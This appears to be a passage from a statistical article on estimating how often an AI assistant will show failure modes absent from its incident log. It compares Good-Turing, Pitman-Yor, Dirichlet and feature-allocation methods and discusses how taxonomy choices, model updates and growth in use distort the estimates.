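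The Gamma prior gives a similar answer, but the choice of prior now matters. With b close to zero, a shape of 1 reproduces the limit of 0.3 per million, and a shape of 1/2 lowers it to 0.19. For the example log of 200 incidents, the same change in shape moves the estimated rate only from 20.1 to 20.05. The prior matters even more for what happens after the first failure, because the 75% chance that the second failure will be of another new kind comes entirely from the choice of α and θ.

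### The most common unseen failure mode

A missing mass of 10% could consist of ten failure modes that each make up 1% of incidents, or of 10,000 that each make up 0.001%. The novel-failure rate is the same in both cases. If there are ten modes, the company would soon find them through further testing, and fixing them would remove the problem. If there are 10,000, the company could fix each novel failure as it appeared and hardly lower the rate.

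These cases differ in the probability of the most likely unseen failure mode. A log limits this probability even when the missing mass is large, because a common failure mode would probably have appeared already. A mode that accounts for 10% of incidents has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being absent from a log of 200 incidents, while a mode that accounts for 1% has a 13% chance.

If a failure mode that the company named before looking at the log is absent from the 200 incidents, the rule of three limits its share to 3/200, or 1.5% of incidents. This limit does not hold for the most common of all the missing modes. Suppose a system has 50 failure modes, each causing 2% of incidents. Any particular mode has only a 1.8% chance of being absent from a log of 200 incidents, but the chance that at least one of the 50 is absent is about 60%. Most logs from this system would therefore lack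 a failure mode that exceeds the 1.5% limit.

Painsky illustrates the problem with cancer statistics from New Zealand. Among Māori women and girls under 30, a 2006 report recorded 58 new cases across 37 of the 75 cancer types it covered, but the other 38 types could still occur in that population. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error among all the possible categories. The limit then becomes the natural logarithm of 20 times the number of categories, divided by n. For 200 incidents, the limit is 3.8% if there are 100 possible failure modes and 6.1% if there are 10,000, so the company has to know how many failure modes are possible.

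Painsky found a limit that does not require this. The method raises the probability of every unseen failure mode to some power r and adds up the results. The sum is at least as large as the r-th power of the largest probability alone. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that cannot be negative exceeds 20 times its mean at most 5% of the time. The largest unseen probability is therefore below

(20 × mean of the sum)^(1/r)

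with at least 95% confidence. Painsky works out the largest mean that any set of probabilities could produce and then picks the r that gives the lowest limit. For 200 incidents the result is about 3.2%, whatever the log contains. The worst case behind it is a system with about 30 equally likely failure modes. The example log, half of whose failure modes appeared only once, looks nothing like that.

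In September 2026, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features*, replaced the worst-case mean with the mean under the posterior. For the Pitman-Yor process, the posterior mean of the sum is

(θ + αk) × (1 − α)(2 − α) … (r − 1 − α) / [(θ + n)(θ + n + 1) … (θ + n + r − 1)]

With r = 1 this is the missing mass, and the limit is 20 times 10.4%, or 209%, which is useless. For the example log, the limit falls to 7.2% at r = 2, reaches its minimum of 2.4% at r = 6, and then rises. So with at least 95% posterior probability, no unseen failure mode accounts for more than 2.4% of incidents, or about one failure in every two million sessions. If that limit holds and the missing mass is 10%, the missing mass must be spread over at least five failure modes.

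Even this limit is cautious, because Markov's inequality gives a loose bound. A direct calculation from the same posterior gives a probability of less than 1% that some unseen failure mode makes up more than 2.4% of incidents. Under that posterior, on average, about 84% of the missing mass belongs to failure modes that each make up less than 0.5% of incidents. This estimate comes largely from the prior, since 200 incidents provide little information about how failure modes far rarer than 0.5% divide their probability.

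A credible limit depends on the prior, so it could be wrong more than 5% of the time if the prior is wrong. Colombi and colleagues prove that the chance that the limit holds approaches 1 as the log grows, provided that the true probabilities follow a sufficiently regular power law and the α in use is less than 0.5 above the true one. A value of α = 0.5 meets the condition on α for every power-law tail. They also simulated samples of 500 observations from four kinds of distribution, fitting the parameters to each sample. The Pitman-Yor limit held in at least 98% of the samples in every setting. When the probabilities were inversely proportional to the square of the rank, it was 1.2 to 1.8 times as high as a limit calculated from the true distribution, compared with 1.9 to 2.8 times for Painsky's. With 1,000 equally likely categories, it was seven times too high and Painsky's was 14 times too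 high.

Their worked example comes from an Italian police operation against the 'Ndrangheta, a mafia organisation, in the Milan area. Investigators had identified 118 members belonging to 15 local branches, but one member spoke of 20 branches on a wiretap. The Pitman-Yor limit for the largest missing branch was 3.7% of the membership, against 4.95% by Painsky's method. A branch of that size would be about as large as many known branches but smaller than the five largest. Nobody knows whether the other five branches existed, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it. The model also treats the 118 members as independent draws, which is doubtful because police who find one member of a branch are likely to find that member's associates next.

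Colombi and colleagues turn the limit into a stopping rule, which ends an investigation once the limit falls below a preset threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the police could have stopped after about 90 members, roughly 30 fewer than under Painsky's limit. The company with the example log could use this rule to decide when to widen access to its assistant. To be confident that no unseen failure mode exceeds 1% of incidents, the company would need a log of about 520 incidents, which would take another 16 million sessions if new failure modes keep appearing at the expected pace.

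All these limits are shares of incidents and assume that each incident has exactly one failure mode. An earlier paper, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026), covers data in which each unit can show several categories or none, as a session with an AI assistant can. After 10 million sessions, if there are at most 1,000 possible failure modes, we can be 95% confident that no unseen one occurs in more than about one session per million. Allowing for 10,000 possible modes raises this limit only to 1.2 per million. The Pitman-Yor limit, converted at 20 incidents per million sessions, is about 0.5 per million, but it depends on the prior and on the estimated incident rate. The paper also proves that without a cap on the number of failure modes, no useful limit can be computed from the number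 of sessions alone. The probabilities per session need not add up to 1, so there could be any number of failure modes at a given frequency, and with enough of them some would almost certainly be missing from the log. A limit is still possible without a cap, but it has to use the counts in the log.

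## How far the answer depends on the prior

The estimate of 10.4% for the example log depends on choosing α = 0.5 and θ = 1. The log contains some evidence about both parameters, which statisticians use in two ways. Maximum marginal likelihood, or empirical Bayes, treats the best-fitting values as known, as in the fits of α above. The hierarchical approach puts a prior on α and θ, updates it with the log, and averages the estimate over the values that remain plausible. Its intervals are usually wider because they include the uncertainty about the parameters.

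Balocchi and colleagues assume that the true probabilities nearly follow a power law, so that the number of failure modes with probability above x is close to L/x^α when x is small, for some constant L. Under this assumption, they prove that the estimates of α from both methods converge to the true value as the log grows.

Neither method can determine θ, even if the Pitman-Yor model is exactly right and α is positive. In a long log, the only information about θ comes from the constant L, which is random under the model. Each system has only one value of L, and many values of θ could have produced it. The likelihood therefore stays nearly flat in θ however long the log becomes, and if the company puts a prior on θ, the posterior will always depend on that prior.

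The choice of θ matters little when the log is long. With 317 failure modes in 20,000 incidents and α = 0.5, increasing θ from 1 to 5 raises the missing mass from 0.80% to 0.82%. In the shorter example log, the same change raises it from 10.4% to 12.2%.

The estimate of α improves slowly. Balocchi and colleagues show that its posterior narrows in proportion to n^(−α/2), because the information about α comes from the number of failure modes, not the number of incidents. If α is 0.5, halving the uncertainty takes 16 times as many incidents, which for the example log means 3,200 incidents, or 160 million sessions. The posterior also narrows around the best-fitting value, which can approach the true α arbitrarily slowly if the power law is only approximate, so a narrow posterior can be centered on the wrong value.

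### What 200 incidents can say about α

The example log's totals do not determine how its other 180 incidents divide among the 20 repeated failure modes. Suppose they are spread out, with five modes seen twice, three seen three times, two four times, and the other ten 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14, 17, 20, 26 and 38 times. The best-fitting values are then α ≈ 0.35 and θ ≈ 5.4, which give a missing mass of 9.4% and about 48 new failure modes in the next 1,000 incidents.

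Many other values of α fit almost as well. An approximate 95% likelihood-based interval runs from 0 to about 0.58. From the lower end to the upper, the missing mass rises from 6.9% to about 12%, and the forecast rises from 26 new failure modes to about 77.

Two versions of the log both have 200 incidents, 40 failure modes and 20 singletons, but they favour different priors. In the version where the 20 repeated modes have nine incidents each, the best-fitting α is 0 once θ is free to vary, and the log is about 160 times as probable under the best-fitting Dirichlet process as under α = 0.5 and θ = 1. In the version where the repeated modes' counts are spread out, the log is only about twice as probable under α = 0.5 and θ = 1 as under the best-fitting Dirichlet process.

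### The example log under a Dirichlet process

A company could reasonably fit a Dirichlet process to this log. The most likely θ is about 14.8, the value at which the expected number of failure modes in 200 incidents is exactly 40. The table compares the results with those for α = 0.5 and θ = 1.

| | Pitman-Yor, α = 0.5, θ = 1 | Dirichlet, θ = 14.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| 95% interval for the missing mass | 6.6% to 15.0% | 3.9% to 10.6% |
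| Novel failures per million sessions | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| New failure modes in the next 200 incidents | 17 | 10 |
| New failure modes in the next 1,000 | 61 | 26 |
| New failure modes in the next 10,000 | 257 | 57 |

The estimates of the missing mass differ by a factor of 1.5, and the forecasts for the next 10,000 incidents by a factor of 4.5. In the urn, the black ball now weighs 21 under the Pitman-Yor process and 14.8 under the Dirichlet process. The Dirichlet weight stays fixed, but the Pitman-Yor weight grows by 0.5 with each new failure mode and should reach about 51 after 1,000 more incidents and 150 after 10,000. A forecast adds up the chances of a new failure mode at every step, and the ratio between the two processes' chances increases as the log grows. The present log directly informs the first step, while later steps depend increasingly on the prior's assumptions about the tail.

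With their parameters held fixed, the Pitman-Yor process gives a 95% interval of about 38 to 84 new failure modes in the next 1,000 incidents, and the Dirichlet process gives about 16 to 35. The intervals do not overlap, so another 50 million sessions would probably show which forecast was better, but an operator who has to decide today does not have that data.

### No estimator works for every distribution

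Ayed and colleagues show that, without an assumption about the tail, no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every set of probabilities, however long the log. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) first proved this in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*.

The proof starts from probabilities that halve each time: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits each share from the second onwards between two failure modes, A and B, giving one a quarter of the share and the other three quarters. Two systems that differ in whether A or B gets the larger part of one share can produce the same log, in which A has appeared but B and all later failure modes have not. The later shares add up to the same size as this share, so the missing mass is 1.75 times the share if B has three quarters of it and 1.25 times if B has a quarter.

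The true values under the two versions of the split differ by a factor of 1.4, but an estimator must return the same number for both because the log is the same. That number is off by more than 16% for at least one version. Mossel and Ohannessian show that such a log has a probability of at least 0.0002 when its length n is 13, 26, 52 and so on, doubling each time. At each of these lengths, they choose the version for which the estimate is wrong. Together, these choices define a single system on which the estimator keeps failing, however long the log gets.

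The theorem rules out any guarantee that estimates will become accurate in relative terms whatever the system is like. But the failure it establishes is tiny, a relative error above 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to improve these constants. The theorem therefore does not show that estimates from real logs are badly wrong.

Ayed and colleagues base their simpler proof on the Dirichlet process, and the example log shows why that choice works. Under this process, the missing mass given the log follows a Beta(θ, n) distribution. With θ = 14.8, its standard deviation is about a quarter of its mean, and this ratio stays about the same however large n becomes. Even someone who knew that the process was the right prior could not estimate the missing mass with a smaller relative error. Under a Pitman-Yor process with positive α, the ratio falls roughly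 as 1/√(αk). It is 21% for the example log and would be about 8% after 10,000 more incidents.

A heavy tail makes the missing mass easier to estimate in relative terms, because singletons keep appearing and provide information about it. Ayed and colleagues show that when the tail follows a power law, the relative error of the Good-Turing estimator shrinks at the rate n^(−α/2), and that no estimator can do better on every such tail. Mossel and Ohannessian note that estimation is also possible for light tails of a known parametric form. Estimation becomes impossible when we don't know which kind of tail the system has. A company that adopts a positive α is assuming a power-law tail.

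### How much precision comes from the prior

If the error is measured in percentage points instead, a guarantee for every distribution does exist. It combines three errors:

- The average Good-Turing estimate differs from the average missing mass by at most 1/n, or 0.5 points for 200 incidents.
- Replacing one incident changes the number of singletons by at most two. A standard inequality then keeps the Good-Turing estimate within √(2 ln(4/δ)/n) of its average, except with probability δ/2.
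- David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved a similar inequality for the missing mass itself, which keeps it within √(ln(4/δ)/n) of its average, again except with probability δ/2.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the three parts are 0.5, 20.9 and 14.8 percentage points, about 36 in total. If the estimate is 10%, this allows any missing mass from zero to 46%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* quotes an earlier bound that is even less useful here, since it allows an error of about 400 points for 200 incidents.

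The Pitman-Yor interval of 6.6% to 15.0% looks like a great improvement, but most of the difference does not come from the prior. The 36-point bound is very cautious, as the worst-case root mean squared error of 5.6 points already suggests. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* also gives a formula for the error that uses no prior. For a long log, the mean squared error is approximately

(1/n) × [2K₂/n + (K₁/n)(1 − K₁/n)]

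where K₁ and K₂ are the expected numbers of failure modes seen once and twice. Putting in the observed counts from the spread-out version of the example log, 20 and 5, gives a standard error of 2.6 points. Two standard errors on either side of 10% give a rough interval of 4.7% to 15.3%.

This interval is 10.6 points wide, compared with 8.4 for the Pitman-Yor interval and 46 for the guaranteed one. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from replacing a guarantee that holds for every distribution with an approximation based on the log's counts. The prior reduces the width by only about two more points. It has a larger effect on the interval's location, since switching between the two priors in the table moves the estimate by 3.5 points.

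### Priors with finitely many failure modes

Both processes assume infinitely many failure modes. A finite Dirichlet prior assumes M of them and gives each the same starting weight γ, so the chance that the next incident is new is

(M − k)γ / (n + Mγ)

With γ = 1, this is the old rule that Good set aside. Under that rule, the missing mass for the example log rose from 4% to 80% as the number of listed modes, M, grew from 50 to 1,000. Most of that sensitivity disappears if we choose γ so that the expected number of failure modes in 200 incidents under the prior is 40. The missing mass is then 3.9% for M = 50, 5.9% for M = 100 and 6.8% for M = 1,000, and it approaches the Dirichlet process's 6.9% as M grows further.

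How the weights depend on M also affects the answer. *Nonparametric Bayesian inference for the Gini-Simpson index* (2026) compares several finite priors. In some, the chance of a new species is simply proportional to the number of species still unseen, while in others the total number of species also appears in the denominator, as it does above.

When M is unknown, it can have its own prior. Colombi and colleagues use a Poisson distribution shifted to start at 1, and they compared the resulting limits on the probability of the most common unseen category with the Pitman-Yor limits. With 1,000 equally likely categories and 500 observations, the finite prior with unknown M gave a limit 3.4 times the one calculated from the true distribution, compared with 7.0 times for Pitman-Yor. When the tail was heavy, with probabilities inversely proportional to the square of the rank, the finite prior's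 ratio was at most about 0.1 higher than Pitman-Yor's.

Colombi and colleagues found that when a finite prior is fitted to data that look nearly uniform, large changes in γ hardly affect the fit but lower the limit substantially. They added a penalty to keep γ from reaching values that make the limit too optimistic.

### Other rules for novelty

Changing the formula for novelty while keeping a positive α makes less difference. Arbel and colleagues compared the Pitman-Yor process with the normalized generalized gamma prior, another member of the Gibbs-type family, and found similar estimates and intervals. This fits their result that all Gibbs-type priors with the same positive α agree when the log is long. Because all these priors share the power law, their agreement is not evidence for it.

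*Species sampling priors through exact augmentation* (Mena, Merkatas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build priors from beliefs about samples, such as the chance that two observations belong to the same category. A reviewer may find that chance easier to judge than α. The chance that two incidents share a failure mode is 25% under the Pitman-Yor prior with α = 0.5 and θ = 1, and 6% under the fitted Dirichlet process. In the spread-out version of the example log, about 8% of pairs of incidents share a failure mode.

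One of their priors also drops Zabell's condition that the chance of novelty depends only on n and k. It splits every weight of a Dirichlet process equally between two categories, so each category has a twin with the same probability. Take ten incidents in two failure modes, with θ = 1. The ordinary Dirichlet process gives a 9.1% chance of novelty whatever the counts. Under the paired prior, the chance is 9.2% if the counts are 5 and 5, but 17.4% if they are 9 and 1. Equal counts suggest that the two modes are twins. With unequal counts, there is a fair chance that the more common mode's twin has not been seen yet.

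Few people would expect failure modes to come in equal pairs, but the example shows that under a consistent prior, the answer can depend on the pattern of counts even when the prior's parameters are fixed. The answer then depends on which patterns the prior makes likely.

### Intervals from a wrong prior

A 95% credible interval contains the truth 95% of the time if the prior is right. If the prior is wrong, the interval's coverage, the proportion of repeated samples in which it contains the truth, can be far lower. Franssen and van der Vaart (2021), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type*, measured coverage for α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the values in the example. They drew 10,000 samples of each size from three known distributions and computed an interval for the total probability of all categories except the first.

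| True probabilities | Coverage, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 1,000 | Coverage, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six categories | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Proportional to 1/rank² | 77% | 79% | 85% |
| Proportional to 1/rank^1.5 | 23% | 4% | 0% |

The discount causes the failure by shifting probability from categories already seen to new ones, whose labels follow the base distribution. In this test, nearly all the categories belonged to the set in question, but the base distribution gave that set a probability of only 16%, so the posterior moved probability out of the set. The bias is proportional to αk/n, while the width of the interval shrinks like 1/√n. With a heavy enough tail, the bias shrinks more slowly than the interval, and coverage falls to zero.

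Estimating α from the data does not help, because a heavier tail leads to a larger α and so to a larger bias. Franssen and van der Vaart can calculate the bias from the sample, and shifting the intervals by that amount brought coverage back to 94–97% at n = 100.

These figures would apply to a company that used the model to estimate what share of all incidents, seen and unseen, are privacy failures. The company would have to specify in its base distribution how often a novel failure is a privacy failure, and a wrong guess could make the interval unreliable. The figures do not apply to the missing mass, because it does not depend on the labels.

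The interval for the missing mass can also fail when all the failure modes are equally common. In the system described earlier, 50 failure modes each cause 2% of incidents. A log of 200 incidents would typically contain 49 of the modes, leaving a missing mass of 2%. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the Pitman-Yor estimate is 12.7%, with an interval of 8.5% to 17.6%. The interval would contain the true missing mass only if the log lacked at least four of the 50 modes, which happens about 1% of the time. Fitting a Dirichlet process instead lowers the estimate to 9.3%, and its interval would contain the true missing mass for about one log in 20.

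This is consistent with the simulations by Colombi and colleagues, in which the Pitman-Yor upper limit on the probability of the most common unseen category held in at least 98% of samples, even with equally likely categories. Overestimating the missing mass makes this limit looser but doesn't make it fail, so its high coverage is little evidence about the coverage of a two-sided interval for the missing mass.

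The company would get some warning from the singletons. A log from the system with 50 equal modes contains 3.6 singletons on average, so the Good-Turing estimate averages 1.8%, far below the Pitman-Yor interval. A gap that large suggests that the assumed tail does not fit the log, so the company should try a prior with finitely many failure modes before relying on the interval.

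## Two assumptions: fixed categories and an unchanging system

Reviewers decide where one failure mode ends and another begins, and companies keep changing their systems. Every estimate so far has instead treated the 40 failure modes as natural units, like species of butterfly, and the next incident as one more draw from the system that produced the first 200. A better prior cannot correct for these assumptions if they are wrong.

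### Splitting and merging failure modes

Suppose an assistant invents a court case and cites it in a legal brief. One reviewer might file this under false statements, another under invented sources, and a third under invented case law. All three categories are correct, but the narrower ones include fewer incidents. The table shows how such choices affect the example log, using the version in which five failure modes have exactly two incidents each. The Pitman-Yor column keeps α = 0.5 and θ = 1.

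| Change to the categories | Failure modes | Singletons | Good-Turing | Pitman-Yor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold every singleton into a larger mode | 20 | 0 | 0% | 5.5% |
| Merge the singletons in pairs | 30 | 0 | 0% | 8.0% |
| No change | 40 | 20 | 10% | 10.4% |
| Split each two-incident mode in two | 45 | 30 | 15% | 11.7% |
| Give every incident its own category | 200 | 200 | 100% | 50.2% |

With α and θ fixed, each additional failure mode raises the Pitman-Yor estimate by α/(θ + n), or about 0.25 percentage points. The Good-Turing estimate changes only when the number of singletons changes. Splitting a category can create singletons but never removes one, so finer categories either raise the estimate or leave it unchanged. Refitting α also makes the Pitman-Yor estimate more sensitive to how finely the categories are split. In the last row, the best-fitting α approaches 1 and the estimate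 approaches 100%.

These differences are legitimate because finer categories make more incidents new. The missing mass depends on both the system and how its failures are sorted, so two companies with different taxonomies cannot compare their figures. One workable rule is to open a new category whenever a failure would need a different fix. The missing mass is then the probability that the next incident needs a fix the company has never made. The company should settle the rule before it looks at the log, because someone could otherwise lower the estimate by merging singletons.

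*Blind-Spot Mass* shows the effect of finer categories on real data. It concerns programs that recognise a person's activity from wearable sensors, and it estimates the total probability of "under-supported" states, meaning those with fewer than τ observations. With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. The data were 1,533 five-second windows from two people in the public PAMAP2 dataset. Defining a state as an activity, such as walking, gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor, in six bins, gave 44, and adding three levels of movement intensity gave 78. Both refinements raised the estimated probability of under-supported states, although the data stayed the same.

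The paper presents its measure as a Good-Turing method, but its reported results use raw frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero. Fourteen activities, six tilt bins and three intensity levels allow 252 combinations, and the 174 that were never observed contribute nothing to the estimate. The same limitation applies to the paper's main result, that states with fewer than five observations hold about 95% of the probability in both a finely divided set of sensor data and 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. In the hospital data, 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that appeared fewer than five times. The paper takes the match between the two datasets as evidence of a general property of deployed systems, but this evidence is weak because the sensor figure depends on the width of the bins.

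### Closed lists, merged entries and ambiguous cases

A closed taxonomy cannot record a type of failure that is not already on its list. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in their financial filings, and gave each incident one of 24 risk types. The 1,901 incidents they could match included 22 of those types. A coder has to assign even an unprecedented incident to one of the 24, so these labels can reveal at most two more types. Adding an "other" category would not help, because after its first few entries, each novel failure would be counted as a repeat of "other".

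The breadth of the categories also affected their main result. Half of the incidents belonged to a risk type that the company had not disclosed either beforehand or in its next filing. The proportion fell to 42% with seven broad domains instead of the 24 types.

Coders can record new kinds of harm if they are allowed to add categories. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents and added a harm they had not found in earlier taxonomies, "overburdening ecosystems". One example is magazines closing their submission portals after a flood of AI-written stories. Twenty-six incidents fit the new category, and coders restricted to the earlier taxonomies would have assigned all of them to existing categories.

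Databases that merge repeats create the opposite problem. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Its editors proposed filing an event as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same causes, involves the same system and does similar harm. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that editors could not otherwise keep up with systems that fail in the same way thousands of times. If the company in the example did this and then counted entries, its log would shrink to 40 entries, all singletons. The Good-Turing estimate would be 100%, and the novel-failure rate would be 4 per million sessions instead of 2. The proposal gives each variant its own number, so the true counts would still be available if editors kept recording variants.

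Counting news reports instead of incidents lowers the estimate, because an incident that two newspapers cover looks like a failure that happened twice. If every incident in the example log had two reports, counting reports would leave no singletons, and the Good-Turing estimate would be zero. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by training a model to predict whether two reports describe the same event, then grouping the reports that match.

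Editors cannot always say what counts as one AI incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 entries and describes several recurring difficulties. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. This could be counted as a single incident or as one for each family, and nobody knows exactly when it began or ended. Reports of car crashes often omit the technical details that would distinguish sudden braking from a misread stop sign, so crashes with different causes end up in one group. Clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among the people classifying incidents but did not eliminate it.

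When most incidents belong to repeated failure modes, random classification errors create more singletons than they remove, which raises the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose reviewers misfile 5% of the incidents in the example log. Of the 180 incidents in repeated failure modes, nine would wrongly receive categories of their own, and of the 20 singletons, one would wrongly join an existing category. The log would then contain about 28 singletons, and the estimate would rise from 10% to 14%.

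### Incidents with several failure modes

Li and colleagues labeled each incident with every failure mode that applied, assigning 557 labels to 499 incidents. When people presented invented citations in court, for example, the harm happened only because the model had made up the cases and the user had failed to check them.

The Pitman-Yor process needs one category per incident. To keep using it, a company could treat every combination of failure modes as a category, but then two familiar failures that happen together for the first time would count as novel. It could instead record only the main failure mode of each incident, but this would hide a new failure mode when the main one is familiar.

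Feature models avoid this choice by giving each failure mode j its own probability pⱼ of appearing in an incident. The sum of pⱼ over the unlogged failure modes is then the expected number of new failure modes in the next incident, which can exceed 1. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, show that the familiar formula estimates this number:

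expected new failure modes in the next incident ≈ failure modes seen in exactly one incident / incidents

If 20 failure modes each appear in exactly one of 200 incidents, the estimated number of new failure modes in the next incident is 0.1. The chance that the next incident shows at least one new failure mode is no higher than the expected number, and it is lower if new failure modes tend to occur together. The possible error grows with the number of failure modes per incident. With an average of 1.5 per incident, the bound that Ayed and colleagues prove allows a root mean squared error of about 0.12, which is larger than the estimate.

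In the data of Li and colleagues, the estimate depends on whether coders count failure modes or harms. None of the 14 failure modes appears only once, so the estimate for new failure modes is zero. Twelve harms appear only once, which gives 12/499, or about 0.024 new harms per incident. The coders recorded at most two harms for each incident, so they may have left out some rare ones.

The beta process, a prior over infinitely many separate probabilities, takes the place of the Dirichlet process here. Its sequential form is the Indian buffet process, in which customers represent incidents and dishes represent failure modes. If m earlier customers have taken a dish, the n-th customer takes it with probability m/n. The n-th customer then tries a random number of new dishes, with mean γ/n.

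For 200 incidents to produce 40 failure modes on average, γ must be about 6.8, and the next incident is expected to add 0.034 new ones. But the same γ implies an average of 6.8 failure modes per incident, which is implausible for most logs. Ayed and colleagues use a three-parameter version that separates these quantities and allows a power-law tail. When they estimate its overall scale from the singletons, the Bayesian estimate equals the Good-Turing estimate.

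Camerlenghi, Favaro and colleagues (2021) criticise the whole family of priors that includes the beta process in *Scaled process priors for Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen genetic variation*. With fixed parameters, these priors forecast new features from the number of observations alone, so the forecast would be the same for two logs of equal length even if one contained ten failure modes and the other 100. Their alternative, the stable-beta scaled process, also uses the number of distinct features observed, which makes it the natural counterpart of the Pitman-Yor process. On cancer-genome data, it predicted the number of new genetic variants more accurately than the most popular competing methods.

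### Severity

The missing mass doesn't measure severity, so *Blind-Spot Mass* proposes multiplying each state's probability by a weight for its consequences. In its example, walking has a weight of 0.2 and a fall has a weight of 1. Someone has to choose each weight, which isn't possible for a failure mode nobody has thought of.

If the log records how much harm each incident did, Chatterjee and colleagues' argument, which removes one incident at a time, extends to harm. The total harm from the 20 singletons, divided by 200, estimates the expected harm that the next incident will do through a new failure mode.

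If 19 of the singletons cost $1,000 each and the other cost $1 million, the estimate is $5,095 per incident, and 98% of it comes from one event. If that event had also cost $1,000, the estimate would be $100. A catastrophic failure mode that causes one incident in 10,000 has a 98% chance of being absent from the log, in which case it adds nothing to the estimate.

The severity labels are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues labeled severity separately from the type of risk, as this calculation requires. Li and colleagues assumed the worst case whenever a report left the harm unclear, which would raise the estimate.

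### Updates, patches, new users and growth

Exchangeability requires the next incident to resemble the earlier ones in every respect that affects failure. Attackers who search for new failures violate this assumption, and so do testing programs that steer towards unexplored behaviour. Ordinary changes to a product and how people use it can also violate it.

Public data suggest that such changes are common. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, adjusting for the miles driven in California. They found that the risk alternated between crises and recoveries, but for deepfakes they found a lasting shift to a new level. They warn that these patterns are rough, because the incidents come from media reports and dividing the history into phases requires judgement.

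A model update usually makes the old estimate too low, because the new version can fail in ways that the old one could not. Suppose that after an update 20% of incidents belong to new failure modes and the other 80% follow the old pattern. The true missing mass is then 20% plus 10% of the remaining 80%, or 28%. On the day of the update, the estimate from the log would still be about 10%, and the Pitman-Yor interval of 6.6% to 15.0% would not contain the true value. New tools have a similar effect, since an assistant that gains access to a payment system gains new ways to fail. An update could also remove rare failures that nobody had logged, and then the old estimate would be too high.

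New users can change the missing mass even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose 190 of the 200 incidents came from consumers and 12 of these were singletons, while ten came from businesses and eight of these were singletons. If the two groups share no failure modes, the missing mass is about 6% among consumer incidents and 80% among business incidents. If businesses come to account for half of all incidents, the overall missing mass rises from 10% to 43%. If businesses leave, it falls to 6%. The 80% is estimated from only ten incidents, so the company would know that 10% was wrong but would not know the right value precisely.

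Fixing known failure modes raises the share of incidents that are novel but not the rate of novel failures, as in the earlier example of fixing the most common modes. Suppose the company closes the log and then fixes all 40 failure modes without causing new ones. The next incident is then certain to be of a new kind, so 10% is far too low as a share, but novel failures still occur at about 2 per million sessions. An analyst who deletes the fixed modes from the log also deletes the singletons, so the estimated rate of novel failures wrongly drops to zero.

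The estimated rate is instead too high if the company fixes each failure mode right after its first incident. The log then holds 40 incidents, all singletons, and looks just like the database that merges repeats. Dividing 40 by 10 million sessions gives a novel-failure rate of 4 per million, but this is an average over the whole period. Common failure modes tend to appear early and get fixed early, so by the end the true rate is only about 2 per million.

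If use grows and the additional sessions resemble the old ones, the missing mass and the rate per session remain correct, but forecasts per month or per year will be too low. If use grows from 10 million sessions a year to 50 million, the company should expect 61 new failure modes next year instead of 17.

Growth in use also makes public incident counts hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These counts are consistent with a falling risk per use if use grew more than 2.4-fold from 2023 to 2025. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that use is rising substantially faster than incidents, although its incident index mixes actual harms with blocked misuse attempts and lawsuits.

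### Letting the discovery rate vary

Some models drop the assumption that the system is stable. Zito, Rigon and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian nonparametric modelling of sequential discoveries*, model the chance of a discovery directly and leave out the probabilities of individual species. If π is the chance that the next observation after n is new, they set

log(π/(1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁ log n + β₂ n

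With β₁ = −1 and β₂ = 0, this is the Dirichlet process. A negative β₂ makes the total number of species finite. The equation has the form of a logistic regression, so it can include other variables, such as where a sample came from.

A company could add a term for incidents that follow a model update. If the coefficient were 1.2, an update would raise a 10% chance of novelty to 27%. To estimate the coefficient, the company needs data from several earlier updates and must assume that the next one will resemble them. The statistical model is also generally not exchangeable, so the order of the incidents can affect the fitted coefficients, which is an advantage when the system is changing.

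Other models keep the urn or the stick but let it change over time:

- *Generalized Polya Urn for Time-varying Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2012) lets categories die out as well as appear, and its method extends to the Pitman-Yor process.
- *Inference for multiple object tracking* (2019) links a series of Pitman-Yor processes, so that the distribution at each time step depends on the steps before it.
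- *The Kernel Pitman-Yor Process* (2012) makes the discount in each stick-breaking fraction depend on how close that piece's assigned location is to a predictor such as time.

These models were built mainly to group or track observations. To estimate the missing mass with one, a company would still have to assume how quickly failure modes appear and disappear, and a log with 20 singletons contains little evidence about that.

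### Using only recent incidents

A simpler response to change is to discard old data, but the company can first check the log for signs of change. If the incidents are exchangeable, the 20 singletons should be scattered evenly through the log, with about five among the latest 50 incidents. Ten or more would occur there by chance only about 1% of the time, so finding that many would suggest that the system or its use has changed.

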